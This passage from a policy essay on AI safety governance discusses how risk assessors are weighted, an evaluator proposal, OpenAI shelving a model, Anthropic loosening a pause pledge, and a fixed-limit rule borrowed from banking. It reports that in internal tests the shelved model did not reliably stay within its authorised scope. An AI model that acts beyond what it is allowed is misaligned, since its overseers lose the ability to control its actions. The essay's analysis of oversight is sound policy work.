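The choice and weighting of assessors also matter a great deal. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.2%, which puts the company over the limit. If the most worried assessor gets a weight of 20% and the others 40% each, the average falls to 0.84% and the company can carry on. Using the same weights for every company prevents open favouritism, but whoever sets the weights still has a lot of influence.

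AI Futures Project raises several problems with its own proposal. It needs competent assessors whom the government takes seriously. Companies will press those assessors to find their models safe, and it is hard to build an institution that can withstand that pressure. A badly run version could displace cruder rules that are harder to game. Governments could also abuse risk estimates more easily than a minimum compute share. A limit on this month's risk gives a company little reason to do safety research that will only pay off years later.

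Evaluators embedded in a company work beside its staff every day and may come to share their view of what is normal. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though each new team would need time to learn how its company works.

### Two decisions in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A limit on compute or exam scores would probably not have detected this, because the problem was how the model used its abilities. As reported, OpenAI based its decision on the model's behaviour across several tests, not on one score that had passed a published limit.

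The decision seems sensible, but it was OpenAI's alone. Managers more worried about a rival's launch might have looked at the same results and gone ahead. Without a limit to compare the results with, outsiders would have struggled to show that those managers were wrong.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows how competition can weaken a promise. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company could leave the lead to less careful ones. But rivals are likely to be close behind when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, so the pledge no longer covered the situation in which it would have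 mattered most.

An exact number would not have protected the promise, because the company that had to follow it could also rewrite it. xAI's limits on lying and on restricted questions were exact, and xAI still removed them four months later.

Banking law offers one way to combine fixed numbers with judgement. Under a 2010 American law, a bank that uses its own risk models still can't hold less capital than the simpler standard method requires. A law on AI could similarly let evaluators hold back a model that had passed every test, but not approve one that had failed a fixed limit. Pressure from companies could then do less damage, because evaluators couldn't waive the limit. But developers couldn't release a safe model that failed a badly chosen test.
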